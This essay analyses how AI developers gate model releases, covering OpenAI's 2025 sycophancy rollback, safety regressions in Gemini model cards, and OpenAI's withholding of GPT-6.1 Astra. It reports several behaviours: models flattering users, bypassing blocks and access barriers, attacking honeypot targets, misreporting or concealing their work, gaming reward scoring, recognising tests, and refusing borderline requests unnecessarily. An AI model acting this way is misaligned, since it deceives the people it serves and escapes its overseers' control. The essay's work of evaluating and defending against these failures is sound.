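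The A/B test could not fill the gap because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. Training had made the model more likely to give answers that earn a thumbs-up, and the A/B test then counted thumbs-up ratings as a sign of quality. A larger trial would only have measured users' approval more precisely. Choosing the most popular of several candidates probably made the problem worse by favoring agreeable answers a second time.

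The expert testers came closest to catching the problem when some of them said the model felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report instead that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found the model too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going, and created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' doubts because users had liked it. The disagreement matters because doubts are easier to overrule when testers haven't identified a specific fault.

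Willison (2025) considers this the biggest mistake in a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Lambert is more sympathetic. He writes that models often seem strange before release, that it can be very hard to say why, and that researchers naturally trust a measurement over a hunch.

### The rollback and the promised changes

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, it had concluded from users' complaints and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

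According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version was also sycophantic. It dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had blamed the last couple of updates. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

A gate that compared the next candidate only with this version would have accepted the same level of sycophancy. Small increases can also add up. If five successive updates each increase sycophancy by one point, all five pass a one-point tolerance, but the total increase is five points. A fixed limit on sycophancy or an additional comparison with an older model would prevent this.

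OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would formally consider hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or qualitative and the A/B results were good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the release process, and improve its other offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model first.
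- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

In July 2025, Georgetown Law observed that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them.

### Sycophancy tests in later system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), its published report on how it tested the model, includes a sycophancy test on fixed conversations that resemble real use. On this test, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast GPT-5 model that replaced it scored 0.052, and the slower GPT-5 reasoning model scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, the fast model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. The card does not describe the fixed-conversation test as one that could block a release.

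These are large improvements, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same scoring method produced the test results, the model may partly have learned to satisfy the scorer, much as GPT-4o had learned to earn thumbs-up ratings. An independent test would be stronger evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for sycophancy that summer, but the OpenAI models named in Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) are all older than GPT-5. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

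OpenAI used its sycophancy test for at least one later update. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on the company's forum, quotes a notice in which OpenAI said that when it made GPT-5 warmer, internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy compared with the previous version. OpenAI lacked this comparison for the April update, although the notice gives no scores.

Later cards report related tests instead. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced one for emotional reliance in October 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has no sycophancy test. On emotional reliance, it gives the model a score of 0.963, compared with 0.995 for the previous model (higher is better), a drop that OpenAI did not find statistically significant. Testing for emotional reliance also covers only part of the problem, because a model can praise a user's bad business plan without making the user dependent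 on the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), which covers ChatGPT's next default models, has no sycophancy result in its safety section either. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI released the model anyway because it had seen no increase in undesirable responses during trials with real users.

As in April 2025, OpenAI gave good results from users more weight than a warning, but this time the evidence was better. OpenAI checked for harmful answers as well as user approval, and the simulated conversations were deliberately harder than ordinary use. A trial can still miss a rare failure, and OpenAI said it would investigate why the trial and the simulated conversations gave different results.

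*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) describes a broader test suite of 596 prompts covering 225 points in the Model Spec, including personality and tone. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Instant on 82% and GPT-5.3 Instant on 84%. The suite averages fewer than three prompts per point, so the total score is a weak measure of any single trait. A model that failed three more prompts because of sycophancy would lose half a percentage point. Guo and Wolfe acknowledge the low resolution and write that OpenAI has more detailed tests for particular issues.

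Sycophancy thus became a reported test in 2025, but these cards do not show that it became a blocking test. OpenAI may run a blocking test for sycophancy without publishing it, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes blocking tests for other kinds of misconduct.

Independent results suggest that sycophancy remains a problem. In *FIGS* (2026), GPT-6 Astra gave sycophantic answers in 27.4% of 390 simulated conversations. An instruction to put accuracy first cut this to 3.1%. But in 110 other conversations, where the user deserved some validation, the same instruction raised Astra's failure rate from 0.9% to 15.5%. A gate should therefore test for coldness as well as flattery, especially when the fix is a new system prompt. It should also include long conversations, because 94% of the sycophantic failures across the eight models tested came after the first reply.

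### Whether the gate needed a better test or a human veto

OpenAI may simply have lacked a test it could have written beforehand. Researchers had measured sycophancy for years. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces the work back to Perez and colleagues, who found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. Anthropic had a sycophancy test in 2022, and OpenAI was already working on its own when the update came out.

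*No Matter Who You Are* (2026) describes one common test. The model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, the user replies, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," and the test records whether the model changes its answer. A gate can treat the user's reply like any other perturbation, because it does not change the right answer.

It is less certain that such a test would have stopped the April update. OpenAI has not published the model's score on one, and a model could defend its answers to factual questions and still encourage a user to stop taking medication. ELEPHANT, a 2025 benchmark, is closer to what went wrong because it measures whether a model uncritically validates users, avoids giving clear guidance or accepts users' mistaken assumptions. Even without a benchmark, OpenAI could have used its Model Spec to write a basic test, for example by asking both models about a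 hundred bad business plans and counting how many each praised. This reading therefore explains the April failure well.

The other reading is that no fixed suite can anticipate every regression, so people must be able to stop a release that has passed its tests. OpenAI concluded that its tests would not catch everything. Testing on a wider range of conversations is a partial remedy. Before releasing a later model, OpenAI tried to estimate how often safety-relevant behaviours would occur in conversations like those in recent use, as its *GPT-5.4 Thinking* explains. This can reveal a known fault in an unexpected setting, but someone still has to decide which faults to count, whereas a human tester can notice a fault that nobody has defined.

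A veto for testers may also block good models, because testers may dislike those too. They were right in April, but one case can't show how often they are right. Suppose one update in 20 is bad, and testers object to 80% of bad updates and 20% of good ones. Only about 17% of the updates they objected to would be bad, so a veto would discard nearly five good updates for each bad one.

Pausing a launch for further testing is much less disruptive than rejecting the model. In April, OpenAI could have responded to the testers by giving the old and new models the same personal questions and requests for feedback, then comparing a few hundred answers. If the new model was no more flattering, OpenAI could have launched it a few days late.

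## Google's Gemini model cards, which publish regressions in released models

Google's tests showed that several new Gemini language models behaved worse than their predecessors in some respects. Google released the models anyway and published the regressions in their model cards. OpenAI, by contrast, had no test for sycophancy when it launched its April 2025 update.

Google's model cards are short documents that describe each model. One table in each card compares the new model with an earlier one on automated tests run during development. Three rows, for text, multiple languages and images, show how often the model breaks Google's content safety policies, which cover, for example, hate speech, dangerous instructions and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. Another row measures the tone of the model's refusals. In cards since December 2025, the last row measures unjustified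 refusals, meaning refusals of borderline requests that the model could have answered safely. Coloured figures distinguish improvements from regressions.

None of these rows measures accuracy on misspelt or noisy inputs, so the losses are behavioural regressions.

### Gemini 2.5 Flash

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) compares two versions of the model with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The figures are in percentage points. A plus in the safety rows means the violation rate rose, so the new model is worse, while a plus in the other two rows is an improvement.

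| Test | Preview, April 2025 | General release |
|---|---|---|
| Text safety | +4.1 | +8.7 |
| Multilingual safety | −0.49 | +1.55 |
| Image safety | +9.6 | +12.9 |
| Tone | +10.1 | +12.7 |
| Following instructions safely | +30.1 | +33.5 |

The often-quoted figures of 4.1% worse on text and 9.6% worse on images are correct for the preview, but the general-release version was worse on both. The figures are changes in percentage points, though they are easy to misread as relative changes. If the old model broke the policies on 5% of text prompts, a rise of 4.1 points would take the rate to 9.1%, a relative increase of 82%. Google's technical report on the model family, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), nevertheless describes the models as maintaining "robust Safety metrics".

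Google gives two explanations. First, it trained the model to follow instructions more closely, so the model now answers some requests that earlier models wrongly refused. The large gain in the last row fits this. Second, people reviewed the flagged answers and found that the losses were overwhelmingly either false positives (harmless answers that the automated test had marked as violations) or "not egregious". The "not egregious" cases mostly involved explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful material in creative work such as historical fiction.

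False positives affect the old model's score too, so they do not automatically explain a rise. Suppose the test flags 50 of 1,000 answers from the old model and 137 of 1,000 from the new one, a rise of 8.7 points. If 80% of the flags are wrong for both models, real violations still rise from 10 to about 27. If the old model's rate stays at 80%, the rise disappears only when about 93% of the new model's flags are wrong. This could happen, because a model that writes historical fiction gives the test more to misjudge than a model that refuses. To check, reviewers would have to read flagged answers from both models, and some unflagged ones to see what the test missed. Google does not publish such a comparison, or say how many of the losses were false positives and how many were real but mild.

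A second set of tests, which Google calls assurance evaluations, provides better support for the release. Evaluators outside the development team run these tests and keep the prompts from the team so that nobody can train the model to pass. Google reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash performed about as well as 2.0 Flash on content safety, but gives no figures.

### From Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 4 Argon

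The plus and minus signs are harder to interpret in the next two cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) describes every figure as an increase or decrease "in performance" without defining the signs, so a reader who took this literally would mistake a fall in violations for a drop in performance. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) doesn't define the signs for the safety rows either, and it describes its colours as blue and orange in one place and green and yellow in another. In both cards, the summary shows that a minus in a safety row is an improvement.

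Since July 2026, Google has printed "Lower is better" or "Higher is better" beside each figure in model cards including Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026).

In the table below, a minus is an improvement in every column except tone. The figures are again in percentage points.

| New model and baseline | Text | Multilingual | Image | Tone | Unjustified refusals |
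|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Flash, against 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 | +3.8 | −10.4 |
| 3.5 Flash, against 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 | +8.9 | +0.8 |
| 3.6 Flash, against 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 | −3.31 | +0.25 |
| 3.7 Flash, against 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | −0.47 | +0.84 |
| 3.8 Flash, against 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 | +0.2 | +1.1 |

Every model in the table has at least one regression. On text, the first three releases improved by a total of 8.35 points, nearly as much as 2.5 Flash had lost. On images, the only improvement is 2.3 points, compared with an earlier loss of 12.9. But Google keeps changing its tests and warns that results from different cards are not directly comparable, so neither total is reliable. The zeros for images might mean that the current test finds almost no violations in any of these models.

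Google's summaries are more favourable than some of the figures. Gemini 3.7 Flash got slightly worse on three of the five tests, but Google writes that it "performs similarly" to its predecessor. Google wrote that 3.6 Flash "outperforms" the previous model when multilingual violations fell by 5.45 points, but that 3.8 Flash's performance had "regressed slightly" when they rose by 5.4 points. The 3.8 Flash increase is the change most like a robustness regression, because the policies stay the same and only the language changes. A gate that checked only the text score, which improved by 0.4 points, would have missed it.

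Google made its next frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, generally available on 13 October 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the safety, tone and refusal scores in the model card are all better. The card is 14 pages long, but Google's separate 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers subjects such as external safety testing, cheating and overreach.

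### Fewer violations and more refusals

A model can reduce its violations by refusing more often. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), the card for a cheaper and faster model, shows this trade-off. Compared with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, text violations fell by 8.14 points and unjustified refusals rose by 5.32 points. Google calls the rise "slight" and explains that the model is more likely to refuse on sensitive topics to remain safe.

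Whether this is a good trade depends on what users ask and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a share h of sensitive requests resembles those in the text safety test, and the rest resemble the borderline requests in the refusal test. If a violation and an unjustified refusal are equally bad, the new model is better when

8.14h > 5.32(1 − h),

that is, when h is above about 40%. If a violation is ten times as bad, h needs to be only about 6%. A service that helps novelists might therefore prefer the old model, while one for schoolchildren might prefer the new one.

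A model can reduce violations without refusing more harmless requests. Gemini 3 Flash reduced text violations by 3.1 points and unjustified refusals by 10.4 points, so it seems to have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A gate needs to measure both violations and refusals to distinguish this kind of improvement from a general increase in caution, because a model that refused every request would have no violations.

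### What the cards leave out

The cards show that Google's tests detected regressions and that Google released the models, but they give much less information about the rule it used to decide. Since December 2025, Google has stated that its models met "required launch thresholds" for child safety, so at least one test has a fixed limit, but Google has not published that limit. For the tests in the tables, Google does not state how large a regression it would accept. Those tests may be unable to block a release, like the advisory benchmarks in NVIDIA's gate.

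The tables also give only differences between models, so a rise of 5.4 points could be from 1% to 6.4% or from 30% to 35.4%. Google gives neither the number of prompts nor a margin of error, although it writes that it expects the results to vary. These omissions matter most for small changes. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), violations rose by 0.10 points on text and 0.11 points across languages and fell by 0.33 points on images. Even if only 1% of the test's verdicts differed between the two models, Google would need about 38,000 prompts to show that a change of 0.10 points was more than chance. These figures do not support the card's claim that the new model "outperforms" the old one on safety. The card's description of the results as consistent with the earlier assessment is more accurate.

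The baseline is sometimes unclear. In the model cards for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, the column heading lists the previous model as the baseline, but a footnote about tone lists Gemini 3 Flash.

According to the 2.5 Flash card, Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal body, reviewed the assurance results and made the release decisions. The card does not explain how the council weighed the regressions. For the evaluation approach, the 3.8 Flash card refers readers to the 3.7 Flash card, which refers them to the 3.6 Flash card, and so on back to Gemini 3 Pro. Google repeats the same sentence about false positives and losses that were not egregious in its cards from 3 Flash onwards, so it is little help in identifying the cause of any particular loss.

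British lawmakers made a similar complaint about the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a letter reported by Fortune (2025), they called the card "minimal" and criticised its lack of detail on external evaluations. Google DeepMind replied that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked the model. In another Fortune article, an AI governance expert criticised the card for omitting the results of tests that try to trick the model into giving dangerous answers.

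Google's model cards cover only the models it releases, so they can't show how often its gate blocks a candidate.

### Small losses and a moving baseline

Developers have good reason to release a model with a small regression that they understand. A gate that allowed no loss on any of five scores would block nearly every model that was only as good as the last, because each extra test is another chance to fail. Delaying a release also keeps its improvements from users. On DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 65.3% of the problems and 3.6 Flash solved 48.6%. Many users would accept a rise of 1.17 points in text violations for that improvement.

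This argument is stronger for some of the regressions than for others. Google accepted the poorer tone of 3.6 Flash because it judged that tone did not affect the model's overall safety, a reason others can assess. It gave no specific cause for the larger multilingual loss in 3.8 Flash, so developers have little basis for predicting whether the next release will recover the loss or add to it.

The main risk of accepting small losses is that they add up, as they could with sycophancy in ChatGPT. Suppose a model breaks the policies on 4% of test prompts, and each of the next five releases adds 1 percentage point, the most the gate allows. The fifth release breaks the policies on 9% of prompts, but its card shows a rise of only 1 point over the fourth. A gate that also limited the total rise to 2 points above the original model would stop the third release.

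Comparison with the original model also makes the loss easier to detect. If 10% of verdicts on 1,000 prompts change between successive releases, the standard error is 1 point, so chance could easily explain each loss. If 20% of verdicts differ between the first and last models, the standard error is about 1.4 points, and chance is very unlikely to explain a 5-point loss.

Google compared both the preview and the general release of Gemini 2.5 Flash with 2.0 Flash, so the model card shows the general release's full rise of 8.7 points in text violations. If Google had compared the general release only with the preview, the card would have shown a rise of 4.6 points, assuming Google ran the same test on both.

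Unjustified refusals may be accumulating in the same way. They rose in four Flash releases in a row, by 0.8, 0.25, 0.84 and 1.1 points, or about 3 points in total. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates these releases from 19 May to 2 September 2026. The total is uncertain because the tests changed, and it is much smaller than the 10.4 points that Gemini 3 Flash had gained.

Google could settle the question by running Gemini 3 Flash and 3.8 Flash on the current tests and publishing the comparison. It already uses an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, as a common reference in some manual tests of its 2026 Flash models, including Flash-Lite, but it published no figures from those comparisons.

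A second baseline helps only if the developer reports it for every test. thezvi criticises Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon for comparing the model with 3.8 Flash on some measures and 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always comes out ahead. He considers the sycophancy results the clearest case. If Argon had scored worse than one of those models on a measure, a table showing only the other would hide the regression.

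## GPT-6.1 Astra, withheld in September 2026 after two regressions

Google released its models despite their regressions, but in September 2026 OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to the GPT-6 Astra model it had released on 3 September. OpenAI has published detailed test results for GPT-6 Astra, the baseline, but apparently none for GPT-6.1 Astra.

### The tests on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a blocking alignment evaluation that an Astra model must pass before OpenAI staff can use it. OpenAI introduced this gate after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. A model that passes goes through a period of restricted use before it becomes widely available inside the company as a coding agent. OpenAI's description of these controls does not specify the tests in the gate or the scores that would fail a model.

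OpenAI also ran regression tests with old jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. These tests show whether earlier weaknesses have returned, but they bias comparisons between models. OpenAI built one fixed set of prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to score badly on it. OpenAI also used some attackers that adapt to each model, which makes the comparison fairer, and counted the model as successful only if it resisted every attempt.

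That rule makes small regressions easier to see. Suppose a model resists 99% of attempts and its successor resists 98%, and the attempts are independent. A gate with a one-point tolerance on single attempts would pass the successor. Over 100 attempts, though, the first model resists all of them 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰) and the successor only 13%.

GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on most safety tests, including those with adaptive attackers. OpenAI released it even though its written reasoning had become harder to monitor. The tests most relevant to what happened next measured whether the model stayed within its authority. The table shows the percentage of runs each model failed.

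| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting Auto-Review | retrying or bypassing an action that a second model has blocked | 5 | 0 |
| Respecting Warnings | working around a barrier such as an "access denied" error | 64 | 19 |
| ExploitGym honeypot | attacking a planted target outside the assigned task | 55.4 | 0 |
| Workplace tasks | causing harm such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak | 18.8 | 3.4 |

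The first three rows are for the highest reasoning setting. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% instead of 55.4% for what appears to be the honeypot test. In two further tests of honesty about the work, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented what it had done in coding tasks four times as often as Astra, and was ten times as likely to omit that its search tool was unavailable.

A zero in such a table does not rule out occasional failures, because a model that oversteps in 1% of runs would still complete 200 runs without a failure 13% of the time. Six days after the launch, OpenAI amended its system card to warn that seeing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports an outside test with the opposite result. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry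 out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in a simulation. Such attacks plant harmful code in software that other people install.

### What OpenAI said about GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on "how it communicates back to the user" about its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

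The details that sound more serious come from press accounts of the Journal's report. Rai writes that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Mint adds that the model continued tasks without asking permission and used external tools when this was unsafe.

The reported increase in deception is a behavioural regression. The evidence for a regression in scope is less direct, because Jain, as quoted, compared the model with a required standard, not with GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI held both models to the same standard and GPT-6 Astra met it, then GPT-6.1 Astra must have been worse. But OpenAI may have raised the standard in between. It had paused training of its most capable models the week before, after a model in training got around a block on internet access on 20 September. According to Mint, that model was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

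OpenAI does not appear to have published a document on GPT-6.1 Astra. Recent entries in *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's online list of system cards, include an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the series, but nothing for Astra. The test names, scores and thresholds are not public. The tests may have resembled those in the table, which would cover both faults, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

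It is also unclear how far the decision was automatic. The press accounts mention internal tests but do not explain who or what scored them. Beaumont reports in the Associated Press article *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that researchers had voiced the concerns, which suggests that human judgement played a part. The blocking evaluation that OpenAI described on 3 September controls use inside the company, whereas this decision concerned public release. The case therefore shows OpenAI acting on bad test results, after it had failed to act on its testers' doubts about GPT-4o, but it does not show an automated gate stopping a model by itself.

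### Persistence and authorised scope

Jain presented the decision as a trade-off. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on what she called "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. Beaumont reports that OpenAI had to weigh this greater persistence against unauthorised behaviour. No benchmark result for the improvement is public.

Persistence is valuable in a model meant to work alone for hours, because a coding agent that stops at the first error message is of little use. But some obstacles are limits that the model should respect. It should try again when a program fails, but it should usually ask the user when it gets an "access denied" message. A model that has learned to keep trying in the first situation may do the same in the second.

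A score that counts finished tasks can encourage this. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, 20 of which can't be finished without permission that the model lacks. The old model finishes 70 of the other 80 and stops to ask in all 20. The new model finishes 74 of the 80 and gets around the barrier to finish 12 of the 20.

| Scoring rule | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Count every finished task | 70 | 86 |
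| Count overstepping as failure | 70 | 74 |
| Also count stopping to ask as success | 90 | 82 |

The new model does 16 points better than the old one under the first rule and 8 points worse under the third. Both differences are real, but only the third rule counts the old model's correct behavior as correct.

Something similar happened when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks. METR estimates how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports an estimate of about 11.3 hours if runs in which the model broke the rules count as failures, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considered neither figure robust.

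Using the same kind of score as a training reward can teach the model to overstep. Suppose the model reaches a barrier. Going around it finishes the task 60% of the time, for a reward of 1, while stopping to ask earns nothing. The training system subtracts 2 whenever it detects the overstep. If it detects half of oversteps, overstepping earns 0.6 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.4 on average, so training discourages it. But if the system relies partly on the model's own report, and omitting the overstep from that report cuts detection to 20%, the average becomes 0.6 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.2, so training favours overstepping combined with a misleading report.

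The two faults of GPT-6.1 Astra could be connected in this way. OpenAI has not published the cause, but in its system card for GPT-6 Astra it called deception a plausible sign of a general tendency to put finishing the task ahead of safety. A possible repair in the example is to give a reward of 0.3 for stopping and reporting the barrier. This would be more than the model could expect from concealed overstepping, and the developer would not have to catch every violation.

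The trade-off can be avoided. GPT-6 Astra, like candidate C in the first section, improved on both measures. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it overstepped much less in the workplace tests.

OpenAI had accepted a regression of this kind before. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI described as "overly persistent", misbehaved more often than the models before it. According to Transformer, the model did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to in about one in 400 coding tasks taken from OpenAI's employees. OpenAI judged the absolute number low and released the model. Without the corresponding rate for GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody outside the company can tell whether that model was worse or whether OpenAI had become stricter after the Hugging Face break-in.

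### The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI planned to keep the base model, the network before the later training that shapes its behaviour. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company would look for the root cause and then use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. Keeping the base model makes sense if the fault arose in the later training, but OpenAI has not said publicly that it did.

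GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their internet access. It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra is a repaired version of the withheld model or a separate model built on the same base.

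GPT-6.1 Astra is more capable than GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI figures reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), it scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

The safety results are mixed. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's summary that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially agentic ones. This is some evidence that OpenAI avoided or fixed the problem with scope. But the new model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called Blocker Deception, which, judging by its name, probably measures this.

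So OpenAI released a model with a regression in honest reporting, one of the two faults for which it had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The new regression may be much smaller, and leaving out an obstacle may not be as bad as concealing an unauthorised action. Readers could check this if OpenAI published both models' scores on the same test. Without those scores, the decision resembles Google's acceptance of small losses in its Gemini models, with no public limit on their size.

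GPT-6.2 Astra also resisted jailbreaks less well, a robustness regression like candidate B's. OpenAI responded by adjusting the model's threshold for refusing high-risk requests, and thezvi considers the problem partly mitigated. If the model now refuses more readily, a gate should also test it for unjustified refusals, which rose in Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as its violations fell.

The equal scores on the alignment tests also call for caution because OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. A model that behaves better in tests than in real use can pass a gate without having improved. thezvi argues that equal scores mean developers are losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models advance. That is too strong as a general rule, since developers can also make their tests more realistic, but a gate should still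 compare a model's test results with its behaviour in real use.

### Anthropic's delay in November

Two months after OpenAI's decision, Anthropic also held back a new model, but for a different reason. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports on a 30 November essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company's misuse classifiers, separate programs that detect harmful use, did not yet meet the standard needed for more capable models. Anthropic would spend six weeks strengthening its safeguards, and would wait longer if they were still not good enough in January.

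Amodei's stated reason concerns the classifiers protecting the model, which Anthropic must have assessed somehow and found inadequate. He did not report that the model had become worse than its predecessor on any test, but he warned that without matching safeguards it was more likely to take unauthorised actions such as hacking, so the model's own conduct was part of the concern. The difference affects what has to be fixed after a gate blocks a release. Anthropic could in principle release the same model once the classifiers were ready, whereas OpenAI had decided that GPT-6.1 Astra itself needed to behave differently.
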